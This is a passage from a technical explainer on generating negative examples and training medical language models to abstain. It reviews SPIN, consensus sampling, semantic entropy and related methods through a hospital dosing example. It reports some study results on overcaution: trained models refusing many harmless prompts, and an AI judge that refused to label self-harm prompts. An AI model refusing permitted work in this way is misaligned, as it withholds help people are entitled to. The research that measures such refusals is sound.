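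For abstention, having a pharmacist mark each of two answers as acceptable or unacceptable is more useful than having them vote for the better one, although both require checking two answers. If only one answer is acceptable, the marks also provide a preference pair. If neither is, they show that the model should have abstained, whereas a vote would still have favoured one of the answers. Developers can also use marks to set a threshold and measure selective risk. A vote provides more information only when both answers get the same mark, because it still ranks them.

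A correction costs more but can show the model what to write instead, including when to ask for the patient's kidney function. In 91% of the pairs in the Islamic-ethics data, an expert wrote the preferred response.

Under these assumptions, getting a labelled error takes the pharmacist longer than writing a good answer if fewer than half of the model's answers are wrong. Duan and colleagues argue that negative examples are cheaper to annotate than good ones, and marking an answer does take half as long as writing one, but the pharmacist first has to find an error. If 10% of answers are wrong, finding one takes 150 minutes of reading on average, compared with 30 minutes to write a good answer. If 1% are wrong, it takes about 25 hours.

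## Can dispreferred responses be generated instead of labelled?

A hospital may have thousands of answers that its pharmacists wrote to nurses' questions, but no answers marked as wrong. Several methods generate bad examples automatically from such a collection. Each method replaces the expert's label with an assumption about which responses are bad, so the quality of the examples depends on that assumption.

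### Self-play fine-tuning

The simplest assumption is that the expert's answer is better than the model's. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses this assumption in a method called SPIN. The method starts with a model already trained with SFT on the good answers, then repeats three steps.

1. The current model answers the questions in the training data.
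2. Each of its answers becomes the dispreferred response in a pair, with the expert's answer as the preferred one.
3. The model trains on these pairs, and the new version answers the questions in the next round.

The training loss has the same form as the DPO loss, except that the reference model is the previous round's model.

One training question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The good answer is that buses have historically been the most popular choice, with a caveat about having no current data. The starting model gave exact percentages, such as 55% by car, which it had probably invented. After one round, its answer had a similar caveat and no percentages. The model became more cautious here because the good answer was cautious.

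Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a model based on Mistral-7B, using 50,000 questions. The model's average score on six general benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with more than half of the gain in the first. Further SFT on the same kind of data added less than 1 point. From the second round, SPIN outperformed a version of the model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4. These benchmarks measure the quality of answers but not abstention.

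### When the model's answer was already right

SPIN never checks whether the model's answer is wrong. If the answer matches the expert's word for word, the two terms in the loss cancel and the pair has no effect on training. If the answer is correct but worded differently, training still makes it less likely relative to the expert's version.

Chen and colleagues derive where this leads. In the ideal case, one round changes the probability of an answer y from p_old(y) to p_new(y), where

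p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × [p_expert(y) / p_old(y)]^(1/λ).

Here p_expert(y) is how often experts would give answer y, and λ plays the role of β in the DPO loss. With λ = 1, the new model matches the experts exactly, so further training doesn't change it.

Suppose a model answers a question about dosing intervals with "every 24 hours" half the time, "once daily" 30% of the time and "every 8 hours" 20% of the time. The pharmacists always write "every 24 hours". After an ideal round of SPIN with λ = 1, the other two answers both have probability zero, although "once daily" was correct and "every 8 hours" was not. Losing a synonym does little harm, but the model can lose "I don't know" in the same way. If the pharmacists knew every answer in the collection, they never wrote "I don't know", and SPIN trains the model to stop writing it too. A model that rightly referred a question to the pharmacist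 would learn to name a dose instead.

The assumption also fails more often as models improve. If a model answers 90% of the hospital's questions acceptably, about nine in ten of SPIN's dispreferred responses are acceptable answers. The assumption was probably safer in the experiments, because the good answers came from OpenAI's models, which were considerably stronger than the model in training, although Chen and colleagues describe those answers as human-annotated.

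### A general model playing the non-expert

A developer can make the assumption safer by having a weaker writer produce the dispreferred responses. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) does this with online conversations between doctors and patients. The doctor's reply is the preferred response, and Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, generates the dispreferred one under instructions to act as a non-expert, keep to concise, high-level guidance and avoid detailed diagnosis.

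Several filters then remove unsuitable pairs.

- The first set removes generated responses that are shorter than 10 words, repeat themselves heavily or contain a standard refusal such as "I am an AI".
- A similarity filter removes pairs whose two responses are nearly the same in meaning, with a cosine similarity above 0.90 between their numerical representations.
- An optional filter scores both responses on features such as length and the density of medical terms. It keeps the pair only if the doctor's response scores at least 0.20 higher.

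(The paper's pseudocode describes a different procedure, in which a language model ranks several candidate responses.)

Bhujel trained a reward model on about 27,000 of these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write responses with high rewards. The project's main aim was privacy, so Bhujel added noise when training most versions to limit the influence of any single record. The table shows the versions without noise and those with the least noise. The rates of possible hallucinations and harmful advice come from automatic checks of 500 responses, so 0.2% is one response. Three language models gave the overall quality scores.

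| Training | Privacy noise | Biomedical questions right | Flagged as hallucination | Flagged as harmful | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% | – |
| SFT | No | 64.2% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 2.40 |
| SFT and generated pairs | No | 63.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | – |
| SFT | Yes | 55.0% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.48 |
| SFT and generated pairs | Yes | 54.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2.86 |

The language models clearly preferred the responses of the version trained on generated pairs, though no clinician rated the responses. The pairs didn't help the model answer more biomedical questions correctly, with or without the noise. With the noise, it was no more accurate than answering "yes" to every question would be, and it correctly answered only 4.6% of the questions whose answer was "no". The pairs seem to have lowered the hallucination rate in this comparison, but the rate was higher with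 them at two of the three stronger noise levels.

These results suggest that the pairs mainly taught style, which is likely given how Bhujel built them. The instructions asked for vague answers rather than wrong ones, so a reward model can distinguish the responses by their level of detail. The similarity filter may also remove the most useful pairs. Two replies that differ only in whether they say "every 24 hours" or "every 8 hours" would probably have a similarity above 0.90, although one could injure the patient.

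One sample response sounded like a doctor's but contradicted itself. The question came from a relative of a man who was coming out of a coma on a breathing machine. The trained model thanked the relative for the query, as an online doctor might, and gave a poor prognosis, as the real doctor had. But it also wrote that the man was "breathing on his own with the help of a machine".

The pairs may harm abstention because they rank a detailed reply from a doctor above a general one from a model. This ranking is wrong when a patient leaves out something essential, such as kidney function, and the doctor names a dose anyway. The model's reply that the dose depends on kidney function would then be the dispreferred response. Because the filter removes explicit refusals, the reward model also never learns whether a refusal is better or worse than a wrong answer.

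### Rewriting part of a good answer

If the two responses differ in only a few words, a model can't rely on overall style to tell them apart. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cuts a good answer into three segments and has the model rewrite only the middle one. In the paper's example, the original answer explains that breaking down the molecule ATP releases energy for a cell's work. The rewritten segment wrongly describes ATP as a reserve for when other energy sources run out.

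A slowly changing average of the model's recent versions generates the dispreferred segments during training, so they improve along with the model. Yin and colleagues report that the method matched or outperformed DPO on general benchmarks, and that it outperformed SPIN.

Methods that generate a dispreferred response by rewriting a segment of a preferred one assume, without checking, that the new segment is worse than the original. Suppose a pharmacist's answer says to measure the blood level before the second dose. If the model changes this to "after a week", training on the pair teaches a real medical distinction. If it writes "before dose two", the pair marks a correct instruction as worse. Razin and colleagues also found that when the two responses are very similar, using DPO to train against the dispreferred response can make the preferred one less likely too.

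### Questions just outside a system's scope

Generated negatives can also be questions instead of answers. Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, trained an abstainer for a system that answers questions about women's health from clinical guidelines. Before the system writes an answer, the abstainer predicts from the question alone whether the guidelines cover it.

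It gives each question a number called an energy. The system should answer if the energy is low and abstain if it is high. In training, the loss compares an in-scope question with a negative one and is small only if

E(negative) > E(in-scope) + m,

where m is a required margin. Models generated the in-scope questions from the guidelines, and clinicians checked some of them.

The easy negatives came from existing collections of general medical and encyclopedia questions. A language model wrote the hard negatives, which researchers often find by searching such collections, a practice called negative mining. The model kept the structure of an in-scope question and replaced its terms with equivalents from another specialty, such as "prostate" for "uterus". This produced plausible medical questions that the women's health guidelines shouldn't cover.

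Easy negatives alone don't determine where the boundary should be. Suppose in-scope questions have energies between 0 and 2, and questions about football have energies between 8 and 10. Every threshold from 2 to 8 separates them perfectly, so the football questions provide no basis for choosing among them. If a question about the prostate has an energy of 4, the system will abstain with a threshold of 3 and answer with a threshold of 5. Both thresholds would get a perfect score on a test with only football questions.

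The experiments show that testing on easy negatives can be misleading. A simple method that measures how close a question is to known in-scope questions had an AUROC above 99.8% on easy negatives, but only 85.5% on hard ones. The energy model reached 96.1% on hard negatives, slightly better than an ordinary classifier trained on the same data (94.9%).

The choice of negatives mattered much more than the choice between these two models. On a mixture of easy and hard questions, the AUROC was 97.0% after training on all types of negative and 78.7% after training on easy ones alone. Scores on the mixture are close to the average of the scores on easy and hard questions, so if the model trained on easy negatives alone scored perfectly on the easy questions, it would score only about 57% on the hard ones, which is little better than guessing. Training without easy negatives also reduced the mixed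 score, to 80.3%, because the model then failed on questions unrelated to medicine. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which calls specific types of negative "not essential" for hard cases.

This method assumes that changing a medical term moves a question outside the guidelines. If a hospital's guideline covers both gentamicin and the related drug amikacin, swapping one name for the other produces a question that the system should answer. Training on that question as a negative would make the system abstain too often. Some of the other training negatives were also in-scope questions, which could have the same effect.

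The hard test questions came from the same rewriting process as the training ones, so real questions from patients may be harder to classify. The abstainer also never sees an answer, so it can't withhold a wrong dose when the guideline covers the question but the model misreads it.

### Labels from an AI judge

An AI judge's task is easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to compare two texts instead of determining what a good response would be, including when a refusal is right.

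*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) compared two ways of getting labels from Llama-3.3-70B. In the first, the model judged each response, giving a verdict such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". In the second, it answered narrower questions, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the response was a refusal, and eight fixed rules turned its answers into a verdict. Both methods used the same ranking of verdicts to choose the preferred response. The prompts ranged from everyday requests to harmful ones, and the comparison covered 443 pairs for which both methods produced a preference.

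| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Pairs under the rules | Pairs under the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | Unjustified refusal | 357 | 124 |
| Helpful answer | Justified refusal | 0 | 295 |
| Justified refusal | Harmful answer | 84 | 8 |
| Other combinations | | 2 | 16 |

The two methods ranked the responses in opposite order in 93 pairs (21%). They differed most over justified refusals, which the rules ranked higher in 84 pairs and the judge in 11.

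The 295 pairs in the second row point to a deeper problem with having the judge assess each response separately. Under the written rules, a request either justifies a refusal or permits a helpful answer, but not both. In two-thirds of the pairs, the judge's verdicts implied incompatible readings of the same request. The fixed-rule method avoids this by interpreting each request once and using that interpretation for both responses. In a hospital, for example, a judge might call a referral to the pharmacist justified and separately call a confidently stated dose for the same patient helpful, and the resulting pair would teach the model to name the dose.

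These figures measure disagreement, not the judge's error rate, because the rules are no more authoritative than the judge. Human raters checked how the model interpreted 200 prompts, but not the final labels. On 43 of the 182 prompts where the raters had a clear view and the model gave a usable reply, the model wrongly marked the prompt as containing a request for step-by-step instructions. On a sensitive topic, that mistake can make the rules count a needless refusal as justified.

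Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO on each set of labels, five times per set. The models refused 45.6% of harmless prompts after training on the judge's labels and 40.5% after training on the rules' labels. They refused about 85% of toxic prompts either way. Training on the judge's labels led to more refusals of harmless prompts even though those labels favoured a helpful answer more often, so a developer can't predict a model's refusal rate from the number of labels that favour refusal alone.

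A judge may also fail to label the most sensitive cases. In the check of 200 prompts, the model answered eight with a refusal or a message of support instead of the requested labels. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. A hospital might likewise get no label for a question about using gentamicin to damage someone's kidneys.

Lyu and Rahmani also cite mixed evidence on judges' reliability. One study found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Another found that judges of harmful content could perform close to chance on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Neither result shows how often a judge would agree with a pharmacist about a dose. Kapoor and colleagues found that a judge's estimates of accuracy in anatomy differed considerably from people's, even with reference answers.

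A judge without reference answers works only if it can recognize the model's errors. It will miss a mistake that both models learned, such as a wrong dosing interval for gentamicin.

### Which negatives teach a model to abstain?

A bad answer paired with a good one teaches a model what to write for that question. To learn when to abstain, a model or selector also needs information about which of the model's own answers are acceptable. SPIN can't provide this because it marks every answer from the model as worse. A selector trained to accept the pharmacists' answers and withhold the model's would learn to recognize who wrote the text. In use, it would receive only the model's drafts and might withhold them all. Bhujel's pairs have the same limitation because one answer always comes from a doctor and the other from a model.

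The energy-based abstainer learns to abstain only on questions outside its scope. A judge's marks on individual answers, if accurate, can teach a model both to answer better and to abstain. A wrong answer can be the dispreferred response in either case, paired with a correct answer to teach better answering or with "I don't know" to teach abstention.

A hospital with good answers on file can therefore use them as references to check the model's answers, instead of automatically pairing the two. Suppose it has good answers to 1,000 questions, and the model answers 900 acceptably and 100 wrongly. SPIN would treat nearly all 1,000 of the model's answers as dispreferred. A judge that compares each answer with its reference and is right 95% of the time would flag 95 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 acceptable ones.

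About a third of the 140 flagged answers would be false alarms, which is too many for teaching a model when to abstain. But on the earlier assumptions about time and pay, a pharmacist could check all 140 for $3,500, instead of $25,000 for the full set. The hospital would still miss the five errors that the judge accepted, and these may include the plausible wrong doses that only a pharmacist would notice.

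## Can a model abstain without any negative labels?

Checking a model's answers against references works only for questions that somebody has already answered. When a nurse asks something new, the hospital has no reference, but it can ask the model the question several times and have it abstain if the answers disagree, which doesn't require anyone to label errors.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

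SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares a model's response with others it gives to the same prompt. If the others don't support a statement, the model has probably invented it. One module of a later system, *SelfCheck-Eval*, makes this comparison by counting words across all the responses, including the one being checked. It adds 1 to every word's count so that no word has a probability of zero, and treats rare words as a sign that the model may have invented something.

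Suppose nine samples read "every 24 hours" and the response reads "every 8 hours". The pool contains 30 words, four of them distinct, so "24" has a probability of (9 + 1)/(30 + 4) = 29% and "8" has (1 + 1)/(30 + 4) = 6%. The module would rightly flag the "8", but it could also flag "once daily", which means the same as "every 24 hours". To reduce this problem, the module represents words as numerical vectors and adds together the probabilities of words whose vectors are nearly the same. If the vectors for "8" and "24" are that close, it can't distinguish the two intervals.

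*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compares the meanings of whole answers instead. The method is meant to catch answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that sampling again may produce a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and then KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The method has three steps.

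1. Sample ten answers to the question, with enough randomness for them to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model decides whether they do.
3. Find the share p of answers in each group, and add up −p × ln p over the groups. The total is the semantic entropy.

In this invented example, a nurse asks how often to give a drug. Six answers mean every 24 hours, three mean every 36 hours and one means every 48 hours. The semantic entropy is

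−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The table compares this case with two others, and shows the entropy that would result if every wording formed its own group.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Entropy of the wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "every 24 hours", 5 "once daily" | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 "every 24 hours", 3 "once daily", 3 "every 36 hours", 1 "every 48 hours" | 0.90 | 1.31 |
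| Ten different intervals | 2.30 | 2.30 |

This version uses only the counts, so it also works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. The main version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers and performs about equally well.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0%. Entropy computed without accounting for meaning reached 69.1%, and a simple probe trained on answers marked right or wrong reached 68.7%. The probe had only 400 training examples per dataset, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this drop because it uses no training examples.

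Long answers need an extra step, since two paragraphs can match on some facts and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then measured how widely new answers to those questions varied. This ranked true claims above false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

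Grouping can also separate answers that don't conflict. When some samples gave the start date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998, the method put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. A hospital's model might likewise abstain because some of its answers add a harmless detail about when to take a blood sample.

Later results vary widely between question sets. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy from 66.5% on general-knowledge questions to 83.1% on life-science questions, using Falcon-7B-Instruct, a model from 2023. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports 77.6% on one benchmark and 60.9% on another. On the MedQA medical exam questions, Wang and colleagues measured 68.1% for the newer Qwen3-8B, compared with 67.7% from counting how many of its eight answers agreed.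 Multiple-choice answers have no alternative wordings to group, so entropy adds little to a vote count.

### Errors that every sample repeats

If the model has learned an outdated schedule and answers "every 8 hours" all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten answers were right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't detect mistakes a model has learned consistently.

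Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors separately, calling an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 82% to 92% when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only 36% to 54% when they were self-consistent. The low range follows almost directly from the definition, because errors that never vary have the lowest possible entropy.

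Other signals did better than disagreement on the self-consistent errors, and labels were most useful there. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 53% to 75%, also without labels. Probes trained on labelled answers from the same dataset reached 75% to 86%, and 81% to 93% when combined with a probe on a second model that read the answer.

Larger models may not solve the problem. On science questions, inconsistent errors became much less common as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters and all the models are now old, so current models may behave differently.

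Challenging a model with evidence can expose some repeated errors without labels. Whenever Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to a question eight times, Wang and colleagues retrieved documents that might contradict that answer, then had the model answer eight more times. Across three sets of medical questions, the majority answer changed on 14.0% to 26.5% of the questions the model had first answered wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of those it had answered right. The documents seem to have caused most of these changes. On MedQA, without documents, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

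However, most of the wrong answers did not change after the challenge. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers more often. It changed 54.2% of its wrong answers on one question set, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question on MedQA, which may be too slow for a busy ward.

### Answers that several models would write

A second model often doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses several models to limit the probability of an unsafe response. A developer chooses k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without needing to know which, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R.

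1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a response.
2. Get the probability that each of the k models gives to this response.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Accept the response with a probability equal to the result.
4. If the response fails, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

Suppose a hospital uses three models and assumes that two are safe. If the models assign probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10% to a response, the two lowest average 15% and all three average 20%, so the chance of acceptance is 15/20, or 75%. If one model assigns a probability of 60% to a dangerous response and the other two assign it 0.1% each, the chance of acceptance is only about 0.5%.

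The risk bound follows from the acceptance test. A round produces a particular response with a probability equal to the average of all k models' probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels this average and leaves the average of the s lowest. That can't exceed the average probability under any group of s models, including the s safest. Adding up over all unsafe responses and R rounds gives

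risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to label unsafe responses to run the method. If the two safest models each give a dangerous response once in 10,000 times and R is 10, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000, even if the third model is always dangerous. But if "unsafe" means a wrong dose and the two safest models are each wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 50%. The method therefore suits rare, severe failures better than ordinary errors. If all the models have learned the same wrong dose, the method will return that dose.

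The models must also overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same responses. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, or 35% for ten rounds. For long answers, the overlap may be close to zero because even two good models rarely choose the same sequence of words, and the method would then abstain almost every time. Short answers, such as yes or no or the name of a drug, leave less room for variation.

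Kalai, Kalai and Zamir tested consensus sampling on pictures that could contain a hidden credit card number. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from one image model, and the third was a version of that model that hid the number. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe pictures in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. It would probably abstain more with separately developed models, because the two safe sources here were the same model and so overlapped completely.

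*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. After R failed rounds, it takes the rejected responses that had the highest chances of acceptance, up to s of them. For each, it adds up all the models' probabilities except the s lowest, then returns the response with the highest total. Its risk bound has an extra term:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ.

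Here Z is the chance that a single round accepts a response, and ρ is the chance that the final choice is unsafe. The proof treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks as the number of rounds, R, grows. But when there is little overlap, such as Z = 0.01, (1 − Z)ᴿ is still 0.90 after ten rounds. The bound is therefore weak in the cases where the original method would abstain.

In the experiments, the new version had a "safe rate" of 77.4%, compared with 12.6% for the original, which abstained 75.8% of the time. The safe rate is the share of runs that return a response from a model designated as safe, so every abstention lowers it. Subtracting the safe responses and abstentions from the total shows that the new version returned a response from an unsafe model in 22.6% of runs, compared with 11.7% for the original. A hospital that can send the question to a pharmacist would probably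 prefer the original. The unsafe models were simulated, and the experiments didn't check whether the responses themselves were harmful.

### Keeping a model to its subject

A hospital may also want to stop its medical assistant from discussing other subjects, even when someone writes a prompt to make it do so. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, an algorithm that combines a large general model with a small guide model trained only on text about the intended subject.

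1. The large model writes a response y to the prompt x, with probability L(y|x).
2. The guide calculates its own probability for the response, G(y), without seeing the prompt.
3. VALID shows the response if L(y|x)/G(y) is at most aᴺ, where N is the number of tokens and a is the largest ratio allowed per token.
4. Otherwise it tries again, and it abstains after T failed attempts.

Suppose the large model gives every token a probability of 0.1 in two ten-token replies, one about medicine and one about tax. The guide gives each medical token 0.05 and each tax token 0.01. The ratio of the large model's probability to the guide's is then 2 per medical token and 10 per tax token, so a limit of a = 4 accepts the medical reply and rejects the tax reply.

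An attempt can produce a response only if L(y|x) is at most aᴺ × G(y), so the probability of the response over T attempts is at most

T × aᴺ × G(y).

For the tax reply and a single attempt, this is 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion. The limit holds for every prompt, because the prompt doesn't affect G. But it applies to each response separately, and there are so many possible off-topic responses that their combined probability could still be high.

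For a medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the large model and trained a guide with 184 million parameters on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. They took off-topic examples from an existing set of general-knowledge questions. Without restriction, the large model answered 73.4% of a set of biomedical research questions correctly. They then set the threshold so that the probability of producing each off-topic example was at most 1 in 100,000, and counted a question only if the model chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer. The score was 66.7% with this limit and 47.7% with a limit of 1 in 10 billion.

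VALID needs no labelled errors. It can keep a hospital's model from giving tax advice, but it offers little protection against a wrong dose of gentamicin, because text on the right subject can still be wrong. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible answer about tax returns but bad advice about showering. Similarly, "every 8 hours" is an ordinary medical phrase, whichever drug the nurse asked about. The guide doesn't take the question as input, and it may be too small to distinguish a correct statement from a similar one with the opposite meaning.

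### Learning from unlabelled answers

A model in daily use produces thousands of unlabelled answers. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses such answers to train a classifier that separates true answers from invented ones.

1. Record the model's hidden state at the end of each answer, and subtract the average over all answers.
2. Find the few directions in which the hidden states vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
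3. Score each answer by how far it lies from the average in those directions. Provisionally label the answers above a cutoff as invented and the rest as true.
4. Train a classifier on these provisional labels.

With k directions, the score for a hidden state f is

(1/k) × Σ σⱼ⟨f, vⱼ⟩².

Each vⱼ is one of the directions, ⟨f, vⱼ⟩ is the answer's position along it, and σⱼ gives more weight to directions with more variation. For example, if three answers lie at −1, 0.5 and 6 along a single direction, their squared distances are 1, 0.25 and 36, so the third is the most suspect.

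The method assumes that most answers are true and that the hidden states of invented ones lie further from the average. If a hospital used it, the hidden states might vary mainly because the questions concern different drugs. The cutoff could then separate common drugs from rare ones, and the classifier would learn to withhold answers about rare drugs.

The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-2-7B on misconceptions (TruthfulQA), trivia (TriviaQA), and two sets of questions about a passage (CoQA and TyDiQA-GP).

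| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 53.0% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.2% | 73.2% | 63.2% | 73.9% |
| HaloScope | 78.6% | 77.4% | 76.4% | 94.0% |

On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on real labels reached 81.0%, only slightly more than HaloScope. Disagreement scores did poorly there, perhaps because a model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it.

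HaloScope still used 100 labelled examples from each dataset to choose the layer of the network, the number of directions and the cutoff. A program labelled an answer true if it was similar enough to a reference answer. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and a quarter were used for testing, which left about 513 unlabelled answers alongside the 100 labelled ones. Comparing HaloScope with a classifier trained directly on those 100 would show how much the unlabelled answers add.

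For drug doses, a pharmacist would have to mark the 100 answers, which would cost $2,500 at the earlier rate of $25 each. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the sample would contain only about five errors to guide all three choices.

### Why somebody still has to judge some answers

Without labels, a hospital can still control how often the model abstains, for instance by withholding the 40 highest-entropy drafts out of 100, but it won't know how many of the remaining 60 are wrong.

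The error rate can't be calculated from the scores. Suppose two hospitals each have 60 drafts with an entropy of zero. All 60 are right at the first hospital, but 12 are wrong at the second because the model learned an outdated guideline. The scores are identical, so no calculation from them can distinguish the first hospital's 0% error rate from the second's 20%. The impossibility theorem showed that even correct examples can't always establish that a model makes no errors, and unmarked answers contain less information than correct examples.

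Judging some answers may also show that no threshold is strict enough. On MedQA, for example, even the unanimous answers were wrong too often to meet a 10% error limit, so a hospital with that limit would have needed a different score.

A system passes the earlier 299-answer check only if every answer is right, so the judged answers don't have to include any errors. The hospital could therefore build its score and confirm its error rate without collecting a wrong answer.
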